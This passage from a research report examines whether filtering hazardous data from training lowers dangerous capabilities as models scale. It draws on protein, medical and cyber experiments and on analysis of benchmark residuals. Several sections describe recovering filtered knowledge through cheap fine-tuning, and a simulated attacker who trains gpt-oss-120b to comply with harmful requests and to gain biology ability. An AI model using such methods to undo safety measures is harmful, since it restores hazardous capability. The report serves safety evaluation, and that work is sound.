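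Experiments on protein models give some support for this. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data, and compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins.

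Scores fell more for predictions of viral fitness (how well a mutated virus or protein functions) than for predictions of stability (whether the protein holds its shape). Stability probably depends more on physical rules that a model can learn from any protein. In a smaller model, leaving out some virus families mostly affected predictions about those families, so the model had learned little about them from the remaining viruses.

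However, harmless data restored part of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead by 0.091. Casper and colleagues had left open whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from texts that pass a filter, and these results show that it partly can for this narrow ability.

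The type of hazard also affects how easily a filter can find the relevant texts. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censorship, notes that keyword filters can remove specific facts or events more easily, while abstract concepts require filters based on language models. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keywords can't separate hazardous from harmless science either, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures.

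More than half of the documents that the word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged in testing were harmless, but removing them hardly affected the general benchmarks. A broad filter may therefore be acceptable for a general chatbot but a serious problem for a virologist who wants help with vaccines. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the hazardous sentences, marking them during training and teaching the model to refuse requests for what they contain. This keeps the model useful to scientists, but the knowledge stays in the parameters, and someone who can remove the refusals could reach it.

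Cybersecurity is the hardest case. Roland and colleagues warn that when the abilities to remove overlap heavily with those to keep, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Their own cybersecurity result shows only that a model became worse at predicting research papers on the subject. Such a model might be unable to name an attack but still able to find the flaw that makes it possible. Filtering could remove facts about particular tools and known vulnerabilities, but a developer who wants a good programming assistant has to keep the code from which a model learns to spot mistakes.

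Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Anthropic's experiment tested skills specific to biology, such as working out why an experiment failed. The evidence for filtering is therefore strongest for recall of specialised biological facts in fairly weak models. A stronger model may reconstruct more of what it never read, so results from larger models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, are especially important.

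## Does removal keep pace as models grow?

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models of a single size. That comparison can show that filtering lowers a hazard score, but not how the effect changes with model size. Filtering might lower the score by the same amount at every size, in which case the score would rise as fast with size as it does without filtering. Or it might lower the score more in larger models, so that the score would rise more slowly.

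### A fixed reduction or a slower rise

The two patterns can look identical in a weak model. The table extends the made-up example in which default training adds five percentage points to the hazard score for each unit of general capability. One intervention always lowers the score by eight points. The other leaves all the hazardous texts out of training, so general capability alone raises the score, by one point per unit.

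| General capability | Default training | Fixed reduction | Slower rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 45% | 37% | 29% |
| 6 | 55% | 47% | 31% |
| 8 | 65% | 57% | 33% |

A researcher who tested only models with a capability of 2 would measure an eight-point reduction in both cases. At a capability of 8, the reduction is still eight points in one case but 32 in the other.

If removal lowers the hazard score by a fixed amount, the score still rises just as fast with capability. In this example, a filtered model reaches the hazard score of an unfiltered one with only 1.6 more units of capability, so filtering only delays the rise. If removal instead makes the score rise more slowly, its benefit grows as models improve.

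The causal model shows when to expect each pattern. Under default training, the hazard score rises by *a* + *bc* per unit of capability, where *a* comes from general ability and *bc* from the hazardous texts that a stronger model also reads. If a filter removes the same amount of exposure at every size, the slope stays the same. If it removes a share *s* of the exposure, the slope becomes

*a* + *bc*(1 − *s*)

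Even a perfect filter (*s* = 1) leaves a slope of *a*, so filtering should slow the rise much more for specialised facts than for skills.

To tell the patterns apart, researchers need filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes and a suitable way to compare their scores. Small models score near chance on difficult exams with or without filtering, and large ones eventually approach 100%, so a gap in percentage points can widen or narrow just because of where the scores fall on the scale.

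### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Such small models have little dangerous ability to remove, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. They gave each model roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of computation at its size, so larger models also got more text.

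They compared a document filter, which removes every web page that a classifier judges to be medical, with a token filter, which removes only the medical words and phrases. For example, one article in their data is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the part about disease. In the version behind their best-known result, a placeholder replaces each medical token.

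The largest model with this token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For the document filter, the figure was about 1/30.

The calculation uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It has three steps:

1. Train a filtered model with an amount of computation *C*<sub>f</sub> and measure its loss on medical papers.
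2. Plot loss against computation for the unfiltered models, with both on logarithmic scales, and read off the amount *C*<sub>b</sub> at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.
3. Divide *C*<sub>b</sub> by *C*<sub>f</sub>.

Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. Parameters and tokens grew together, so computation grew with the square of model size. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore matched an unfiltered model with about 22 million, and the document-filtered model matched one with about 330 million.

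A model with 22 million parameters is smaller than any in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the line beyond the smallest unfiltered model. It is safer to read it as "thousands". The figure also makes the difference in loss seem larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, a ratio of 1/7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher, and 1/30 a loss 19% higher.

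What matters for the trend is how the ratio changes with size. Suppose that the loss on medical text is *KC*<sup>−*p*</sup> for unfiltered models and *MC*<sup>−*q*</sup> for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

*C*<sub>b</sub>/*C*<sub>f</sub> = (*K*/*M*)<sup>1/*p*</sup> × *C*<sub>f</sub><sup>*q*/*p* − 1</sup>

If *p* and *q* are equal, the ratio is the same at every model size, so filtering is equivalent to reducing computation by a fixed factor. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the ratio shrinks as models grow. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered models and a shrinking ratio for both kinds of filter, so filtering slowed the rise in medical knowledge in their experiment.

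The filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford are referring to this widening gap when they write that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

The loss of knowledge also showed up in exams. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, with no noticeable loss in science and humanities subjects outside biology and medicine. The smaller models were too weak for these exams to be informative, so the evidence on how filtering's effect changes with model size comes only from how well the models predict text.

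Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with other subjects. They trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters on data without cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on these subjects widened with size. The filtered models stayed close to the unfiltered ones on general text and on virology, which they kept in the data for this experiment. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

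They suggest that the gap widens because larger unfiltered models learn more of what the filter withholds. A small model improves on a technical paper mostly by learning how sentences work, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its further improvement comes from learning the subject, which a filtered model has little chance to do.

### Why the pattern could reverse

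Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in much larger models. Such models learn more from each example, so they might learn a dangerous ability from the few texts the filter misses. They might also learn it from a few examples in the prompt, which a search tool could supply. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Their experiments with faulty labels show why missed texts are a concern. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, which left some medical tokens in the data and removed some non-medical ones. When the labels were otherwise good, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

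A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of other text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, larger models with stricter filtering came closer to the ideal of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge. However, the strictest filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

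Good labels may also become harder to get. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to help label their data, and it was far more capable than any model they trained. A company training the world's most capable model would have to use a weaker model for labelling, and nobody yet knows how much weaker that model can be before the filter stops working.

### Protein models

Protein models provide a second test of whether filtering slows the rise, using a measure closer to a practical ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Any change in the effect of filtering therefore comes from model size, not from larger models being trained on more data.

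Without filtering, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. It rose by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

The filtered models thus got 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins and 99% on the rest. In the causal model, this would make *a* about a third of the slope for viral proteins. The estimate is rough because the 36% has a 95% interval of 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

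The table shows the effect at each model size. The second column is the change in the correlation on viral proteins. The last two columns show the increase in loss on viral proteins, first from removing all viral proteins and then from also removing their close relatives in other organisms.

| Parameters | Change in mutation prediction | Increase in loss | Further increase without close relatives |
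|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | −0.019 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | 0.173 | 0.086 |

The first three changes in mutation prediction are small enough to be due to chance. If Maiwald and colleagues had tested only models of up to 150 million parameters, they would have found no clear effect.

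The last column shows that the choice of filter also matters more in larger models. Filtering out only viral proteins removes less than 1% of the data, while filtering out their relatives as well removes nearly 5%. The stricter filter added almost nothing to the effect on the loss at 8 million parameters, but increased it by half at 3 billion. The larger models had evidently learned something about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms.

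The gap also widened during training. In the model with 650 million parameters, the extra loss from removing viral proteins grew from 0.038 after 25,000 training steps to 0.107 after 150,000. The original models with this design trained for 500,000 steps, so Maiwald and colleagues expect longer training would have increased the effect.

However, most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. They supplied only six of the 31 viral mutation tests, but those six accounted for a little over half of the total fall in correlation. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on those six tests and about 0.07 on the other 25.

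Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering usually worsened predictions more for families that the unfiltered model had predicted well. This makes sense because filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned.

The average may be misleading for safety, because filtering slowed the rise for viral proteins as a group but had little effect on some of the viruses that matter most. At 650 million parameters, removing viral proteins raised the loss by 0.361 for human viruses that are not on biosecurity control lists, by 0.070 for listed viruses other than influenza A, and by 0.008 for influenza A.

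### Does recovery become harder too?

A slower rise offers less protection if someone can cheaply restore the missing knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models further on viral proteins, the most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $47 to $79. At the same prices, the equivalent recovery at 650 million parameters cost about $14 to $15.

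The computation required therefore rose by a factor of three to six while the number of parameters rose by a factor of almost five. Much of this increase may be due to the larger model using 4.1 times as much computation per token, and it may have needed no more tokens than the smaller one. The number of tokens clearly increased between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

The two studies found opposite trends in how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that, to recover, larger models needed further training equal to a smaller share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share, and they note the disagreement. They had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but they also had more to recover, which outweighed their faster learning.

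Part of the disagreement may come from how each study set its training budget. The protein models all had the same amount of original training, so the share rises whenever recovery takes more tokens. In the medical experiment, the amount of original training text grew about 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the share would fall unless recovery tokens grew at least as much. The two studies could therefore disagree about shares even if larger models needed more recovery tokens in both.

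Both studies define recovery as matching an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target rises as models grow. But an attacker may need only a certain level of ability. The larger filtered protein models gained more from the same number of steps, so they might reach a given level with fewer tokens, even though they need more to catch up completely. The increase in training needed for full recovery is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

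Filtering and unlearning also differ in how easily the removed knowledge can be recovered. In Li and colleagues' results, the unlearning method RMU lowered the biology scores of three models of different sizes to similar levels, between 31% and 34%. But Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, those treated with RMU became easier to restore at a faster rate than filtered ones did. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after the strongest token filter. RMU can therefore keep a larger model's score low while the underlying knowledge becomes relatively easier to recover.

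### Gradient masking and missed texts

If missed texts would make filtering fail in large models, a method that tolerates them could be especially useful. One candidate is Selective Gradient Masking, which confines knowledge of a subject to parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues tested it by running their Spanish experiment at several model sizes.

The researchers measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled Spanish text that the model in effect retains after the deletion. For example, the model that retained the equivalent of 965,000 out of 144 million tokens had a leakage of about 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is always 1.

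Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the number of dedicated parameters in each layer's main components stayed fixed and they made up a smaller share of each larger model. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

A falling leakage rate doesn't guarantee that a larger model retains less Spanish, since larger models are also trained on more text. If the amount of unlabelled Spanish grows eightfold and the leakage rate only halves, the amount that leaks through is equivalent to four times as much Spanish text. The larger model could therefore retain more Spanish than the smaller one, though much less than if it had learned normally from all of its training text.

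Shilov and colleagues contrast their result with research on data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data. In that research, the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same is true of missed hazardous texts, a filter that misses a constant share of them will let through too many as the data grow, so larger models will need more accurate filters.

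This concern is consistent with the results on medicine, where the filters also missed some texts, but too few to reverse the trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Gradient masking might postpone such a reversal, but the evidence comes only from very small models, across an eightfold range of sizes. The subject in those tests was also much easier to separate from English stories than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

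### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a test at a much larger scale. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the medical experiment. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training texts and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept the material that teaches general coding.

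Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts. Each model had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

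Without data removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. Removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about 17%, to 47.7 points.

Scores near the top of the scale may understate the effect, since the last few tasks are probably the hardest. One way to correct for this is to compare the odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) on a logarithmic scale. Removal reversed about 27% of the gain by that measure, and most of the gain remained by either measure.

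The reduction still mattered for Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below that, but would have scored above it without the cuts.

The score most likely stayed high because general coding skill carries over to hacking. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website lists coding among the model's major advances. Since Moonshot kept the coding data, the model could still practise finding bugs. In the causal model, *a* is large for this test, so most of the slope remained after the hazardous data was removed.

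Medicine is different because a model can't work out many medical facts from other subjects. The medical filter also covered the whole subject, including ordinary clinical knowledge, while Moonshot removed only the offensive material and wanted to keep the core of the subject. A fairer medical comparison would be to train a model on all of medicine except a few dangerous procedures and then test whether it could work those out.

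The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the new model was built on the same base as Kimi K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If that base had already learned from texts about hacking, cutting such texts from later training could not have removed what it knew. Rathi and Radford found, in models of up to 521 million parameters, that filtering only towards the end of training was far less effective than filtering throughout.

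The shared base also means that the jump from 33.3% came from further training, not a larger model. The medical and protein experiments tested a different kind of growth, because they varied model size. If Kimi K3 was unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, part of the jump may have been hacking skill catching up with general ability.

Moonshot's three scores are not enough to tell whether removal lowered scores by a fixed amount or slowed their rise. If the same cuts would also have lowered Kimi K3's score by about 9.5 points, the reduction is fixed, and the next model's score will rise as much as it would have without them. If the cuts would have left Kimi K3's score unchanged, they slowed the rise by about 17%. To find out, Moonshot would have to apply the same cuts to Kimi K3's training and test the resulting model.

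## Which departures from the trend matter?

Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its data cuts, but few developers publish a comparison like this. For most models, outsiders have only ordinary test scores. They can still use these to estimate the residual, which is a model's hazard score minus the score its general capability predicts. A large negative residual may mean that the developer removed hazard knowledge, but unusual training data, refusals and poor testing can also produce one.

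### How to compute a residual

The calculation starts with a reference set of models that went through default training. The set excludes models with hazard filters or unlearning, because including them would lower the trend and make the next filtered model look ordinary.

The fitted line also has to exclude the model under examination. A fitted line moves towards every point it includes, especially points at the ends of the range. With ten models evenly spaced in capability, including the most capable one in the fit would shrink its measured departure by about 35%, so a true gap of 10 points would look like 6.5. It makes sense to exclude the developer's other models too, since they probably share much of its training data.

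A straight line through WMDP percentages would eventually fall below the 25% expected from guessing or rise above 100%. An S-shaped curve avoids this:

expected score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(α + β*G*)</sup>)

Here *G* is general capability, and α and β are constants fitted to the reference models. If some of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model would score below 100%, so the 0.75 should be smaller.

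The same adjustment works on single scores. The analyst converts a score *p* to *k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing, and fits a straight line to the log odds, ln(*k*/(1 − *k*)). On this scale, a fall from 35% to 30% is almost three times as large as a fall from 65% to 60%. Scores near the 25% expected from guessing are also noisier on this scale, so the fit should give them less weight.

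The remaining question is how large a residual could arise without any removal. A confidence interval for the line is too narrow, because it covers only uncertainty about where the line runs. A prediction interval also covers the scatter of individual models around it:

predicted log odds ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*G*<sub>0</sub> − *Ḡ*)²/Σ(*G*<sub>i</sub> − *Ḡ*)²)

Here, *s* is the typical scatter, *n* is the number of reference models, *Ḡ* is their average capability and *G*<sub>0</sub> is the capability of the model being examined. For a 95% interval, the multiplier *t* is about 2 when there are many reference models, but much larger when there are few.

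A residual of five or six points on one test is within ordinary scatter. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted benchmark scores from one another, their median error was 4.6 points. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a 90% interval would extend about 11 points either way. Predictions for newly released models, based only on earlier models' results and five of the new model's own scores, were about as accurate, with a median error of 4.83 points.

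Searching for outliers makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks 13 ordinary models has about a 75% chance of finding at least one outside its 90% interval, if the errors are independent.

### Beam's chemistry score

Beam, an open-weight model that the company Reflection announced in October 2026, may have a negative residual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) reports that Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, while Kimi K3 scored 77%.

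The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.40 points for Beam and 2.08 for Kimi K3. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.40² + 2.08²), or 3.18 points. The 14.6-point gap is therefore about 4.6 standard errors, far more than the choice of questions is likely to explain.

Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparison more precise. In the extreme case where Kimi K3 correctly answered every question that Beam did, the standard error would fall to about 1.75 points, and the gap would be more than eight standard errors.

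Kimi K3 is also the stronger model, so this gap is a residual only after adjusting for capability. The table gives percentage scores on three general tests and on WMDP chemistry. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many subjects, and SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall.

| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
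| GPQA Diamond | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.8 | 40.9 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| WMDP chemistry | 62.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |

GLM-5.2 is a closer match for Beam than Kimi K3 is. GLM-5.2 and Beam score within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA Verified, but GLM-5.2 is 15 points ahead in chemistry. Differences in general capability therefore seem to explain little of the gap.

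Prediction intervals show how uncertain Beam's departure from the trend still is. A line fitted to the other three models, with Humanity's Last Exam as the measure of capability, predicts a chemistry score of 78% for Beam, with a 95% interval from 60% to 91%. Beam's score is about 16 points below the prediction but inside the interval. With GPQA Diamond as the measure, the prediction is again 78%, but the interval is narrower, from 65% to 88%, and Beam's score falls below it.

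Three reference models are far too few, since *t* is then 12.7. Two of them also come from the same developer, and it isn't clear that all three went through default training. A proper estimate would need many more models and a broader capability score. For now, Beam's chemistry score is suspiciously low but not unique. The lowest score in Reflection's comparison was 58.6%.

### Unusual training data

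Reflection doesn't describe any removal of chemistry knowledge that would explain Beam's score. It says it filtered harmful content from the training data, but lists only sexual material and personal information. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models.

The training mix is a more likely cause. Beam's training text was 35% code and 24% science, mathematics and related subjects. Such a mix can teach a model a lot of general science while containing little of the specialised chemistry in WMDP. The table doesn't show the other models' training data, so this explanation is a guess.

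The scoring method may also have contributed. Reflection used the usual WMDP method, in which a model answers without reasoning first, while the general scores come from models that could reason at length. If Beam depends more on reasoning than the others do, its general scores would overstate what it can recall without reasoning. This is plausible because Beam uses only 23.4 billion parameters for each token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.2 and 104 billion for Kimi K3. Repeating the chemistry test with reasoning switched on would help settle this.

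The effect of specialised training is easier to see in Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built for research on writing code and introduced in *CWM* (2025). With extra computation at test time, it scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 62.4% on the same test, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

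Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the hazard scores of CWM and three other open models. The first three columns are WMDP scores. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test, has questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The last column shows how many professional-level hacking challenges each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | VCT | Challenges solved (of 40) |
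|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 27.3% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 25.7% | 10 |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 23.8% | 10 |

CWM's residual depends on how the analyst measures capability. Its coding ability predicts scores close to those of gpt-oss-120b, but it scores eight points lower in biology and nine lower in chemistry. Its scores look normal for its size. Qwen-2.5 32B, an older general model of the same size, scored 81%, 61% and 61% on the three parts in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests.

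CWM is also slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b in cybersecurity, where its training on code should help. It trails Qwen3-Coder, another coding model, by about five points in both biology and cybersecurity, which fits this explanation less well. Still, CWM's scores are what one would expect from a fairly small model that learned mostly about code, even if no hazard knowledge had been removed.

A capability score based mainly on coding would therefore produce false signs that hazard knowledge had been removed. The reference benchmarks should cover factual knowledge as well as coding and reasoning, and the analyst should check whether the residual remains after adding a second capability factor. Where possible, the reference set should also include other models with a similar specialisation.

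### A declared filter with little visible effect

The opposite case is gpt-oss-120b, which has a high biology score even though OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data. OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

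gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP biology in Meta's tests. Assuming it picked at random among the four options when it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 82% of the questions without guessing.

The differences between subjects are also the opposite of what a successful biology filter would produce. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1 points below Llama 4 Maverick in biology, 3.2 below in chemistry and 9.1 below in cybersecurity. The order is the same in log odds, so the ceiling on biology scores doesn't explain it. On VCT, gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher than Maverick.

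Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general benchmarks whose developers hadn't halved the biology data in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals so that both models would answer. They had expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but they found that gpt-oss-120b was "not off trend".

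This is closer to a matched comparison than most, but o4-mini is still a different model. The comparison also mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. Wallace and colleagues don't say that o4-mini was trained without the hazard filter, so both models may have been filtered. In that case, even a filter that worked well would produce no difference between them.

Halving the data might do little because the same fact can appear in several documents. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer drops each with a probability of one half, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 32. If the developer keeps every document but repeats it less often, no fact disappears. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* instead removed every document it flagged.

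A declared filter is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks hazard knowledge. To show what its filter achieved, OpenAI would have to publish how much text the filter removed and test a version of the model trained without the filter. Wallace and colleagues cautiously see one benefit in their result. If the filter left no gap in the model's biology knowledge, an attacker may gain little by just training the model on more biology texts.

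### A gap with no declared intervention

Kimi K3 had a large gap in hacking ability that Moonshot hadn't announced as a safety measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing bodies, examined the model in July 2026 and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

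The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

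The other test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5.

Refusals don't explain the gap, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks and the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. But UK AISI and CAISI measured only cyber abilities, so calculating a residual would also require comparing the same models' general capability.

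Whether Kimi K3 departs from the trend depends on which models it is compared with. Among open models, it seems to follow the trend. It beats GLM-5.2 on general tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and also on ExploitBench (32% to 24%) and in the network attack, where it reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Any shortfall from the trend appears only in comparison with the US models.

The Decoder suggests an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so its models' answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but little work on exploits. If the accusation is true, Moonshot would have unintentionally trained Kimi K3 on filtered data.

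The test results fit the distillation account but don't establish it. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort than US developers on training its model to find and exploit flaws. The distillation account would gain support if Kimi K3 were also weak in other subjects that Anthropic's classifiers block. The gap alone can't show whether the cause was missing data, less training on these tasks or a deliberate but undisclosed safety measure.

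### When the test creates the residual

Some residuals come from how people run the tests, and refusals are the clearest example. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline.

Refusals rarely matter on WMDP, where gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of the biology questions. On other tests, evaluators can also report accuracy among answered questions, which is *p*/(1 − *r*) for a model that has overall accuracy *p* and refuses a share *r* of the questions. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on the World-Class Biology test. Excluding them raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. This correction can mislead if the refused questions are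 harder or easier than the rest.

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a model can do, has a similar effect. Meta's evaluators tried six sets of general instructions on CWM. CWM's accuracy on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which asks about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, ranged from 28.9% to 34.0%. One line telling the model to work step by step produced the highest accuracy, and a long script for an expert virologist produced the lowest.

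The number of attempts can also change a model's rank. On one multi-step DNA design task, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh, but its best result in three attempts averaged 51.6%, which put it fifth. Small details of marking can affect scores too. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and Reflection had to remove it so that its software wouldn't treat clear answers as missing.

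Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that different testing software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. Scores from different teams therefore shouldn't be used to calculate the same residual without checking that the tests were comparable. For example, Meta let gpt-oss-120b reason when it measured the model's 73.3% in chemistry, while Reflection measured Beam's 62.4% without reasoning.

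Exposure to the test questions can shift a residual in the opposite direction. In the LeakScale experiment, Singh also tested models on reworded versions of the tasks whose private facts they had learned. Exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points, nearly as much as with the original wording. When Singh also changed the structure of the databases or programs but kept the underlying problem, exposure still raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

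A common check for exposure is to reword a test and see whether the score falls. Singh's results show that this check can miss much of the effect, because the model's advantage carries over to the reworded version. But Singh repeated each training record 32 times, so a model trained just once on a web page containing a WMDP question would probably gain less.

Exposure to test questions can also make it look as if a model's training data was filtered for hazardous knowledge when it wasn't. WMDP has been public since 2024, so many newer models may have been trained on its questions. If most of the reference models were, a model whose developer removed published test questions from its training data would fall below the trend, even if it knew just as much chemistry.

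### Models above the trend

Residuals above the trend deserve as much attention as those below it. A model with much more hazard knowledge than its general capability predicts could pass a safety check based only on general capability or training compute.

Someone could produce such a model deliberately. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, search the web and answer biology questions, expecting little change in its general ability. On four tests from SecureBio, the model did about as well on average as o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so a WMDP score for this version would be almost meaningless.

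Positive residuals also show how much scatter is normal. If differences in data and testing push scores above the trend as often as below it, the largest positive residuals indicate how large a negative residual could be even if no hazard knowledge was removed. An analyst who examines only low scores will find some in any large set of models, and may mistake them for the result of successful safety measures.

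Looking for departures from the trend in only one direction can mislead, and a report that mentioned only Beam's chemistry result would give a false impression of its hazard knowledge as a whole. Beam came first among 13 models on the pathogen test HPCT with 61%, ahead of the generally stronger Kimi K3 at 60%, and tied for third on VCT. HPCT has only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of almost five points. Beam's first place therefore means little, but its score was at least close to those of the strongest open models.

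### The absolute score

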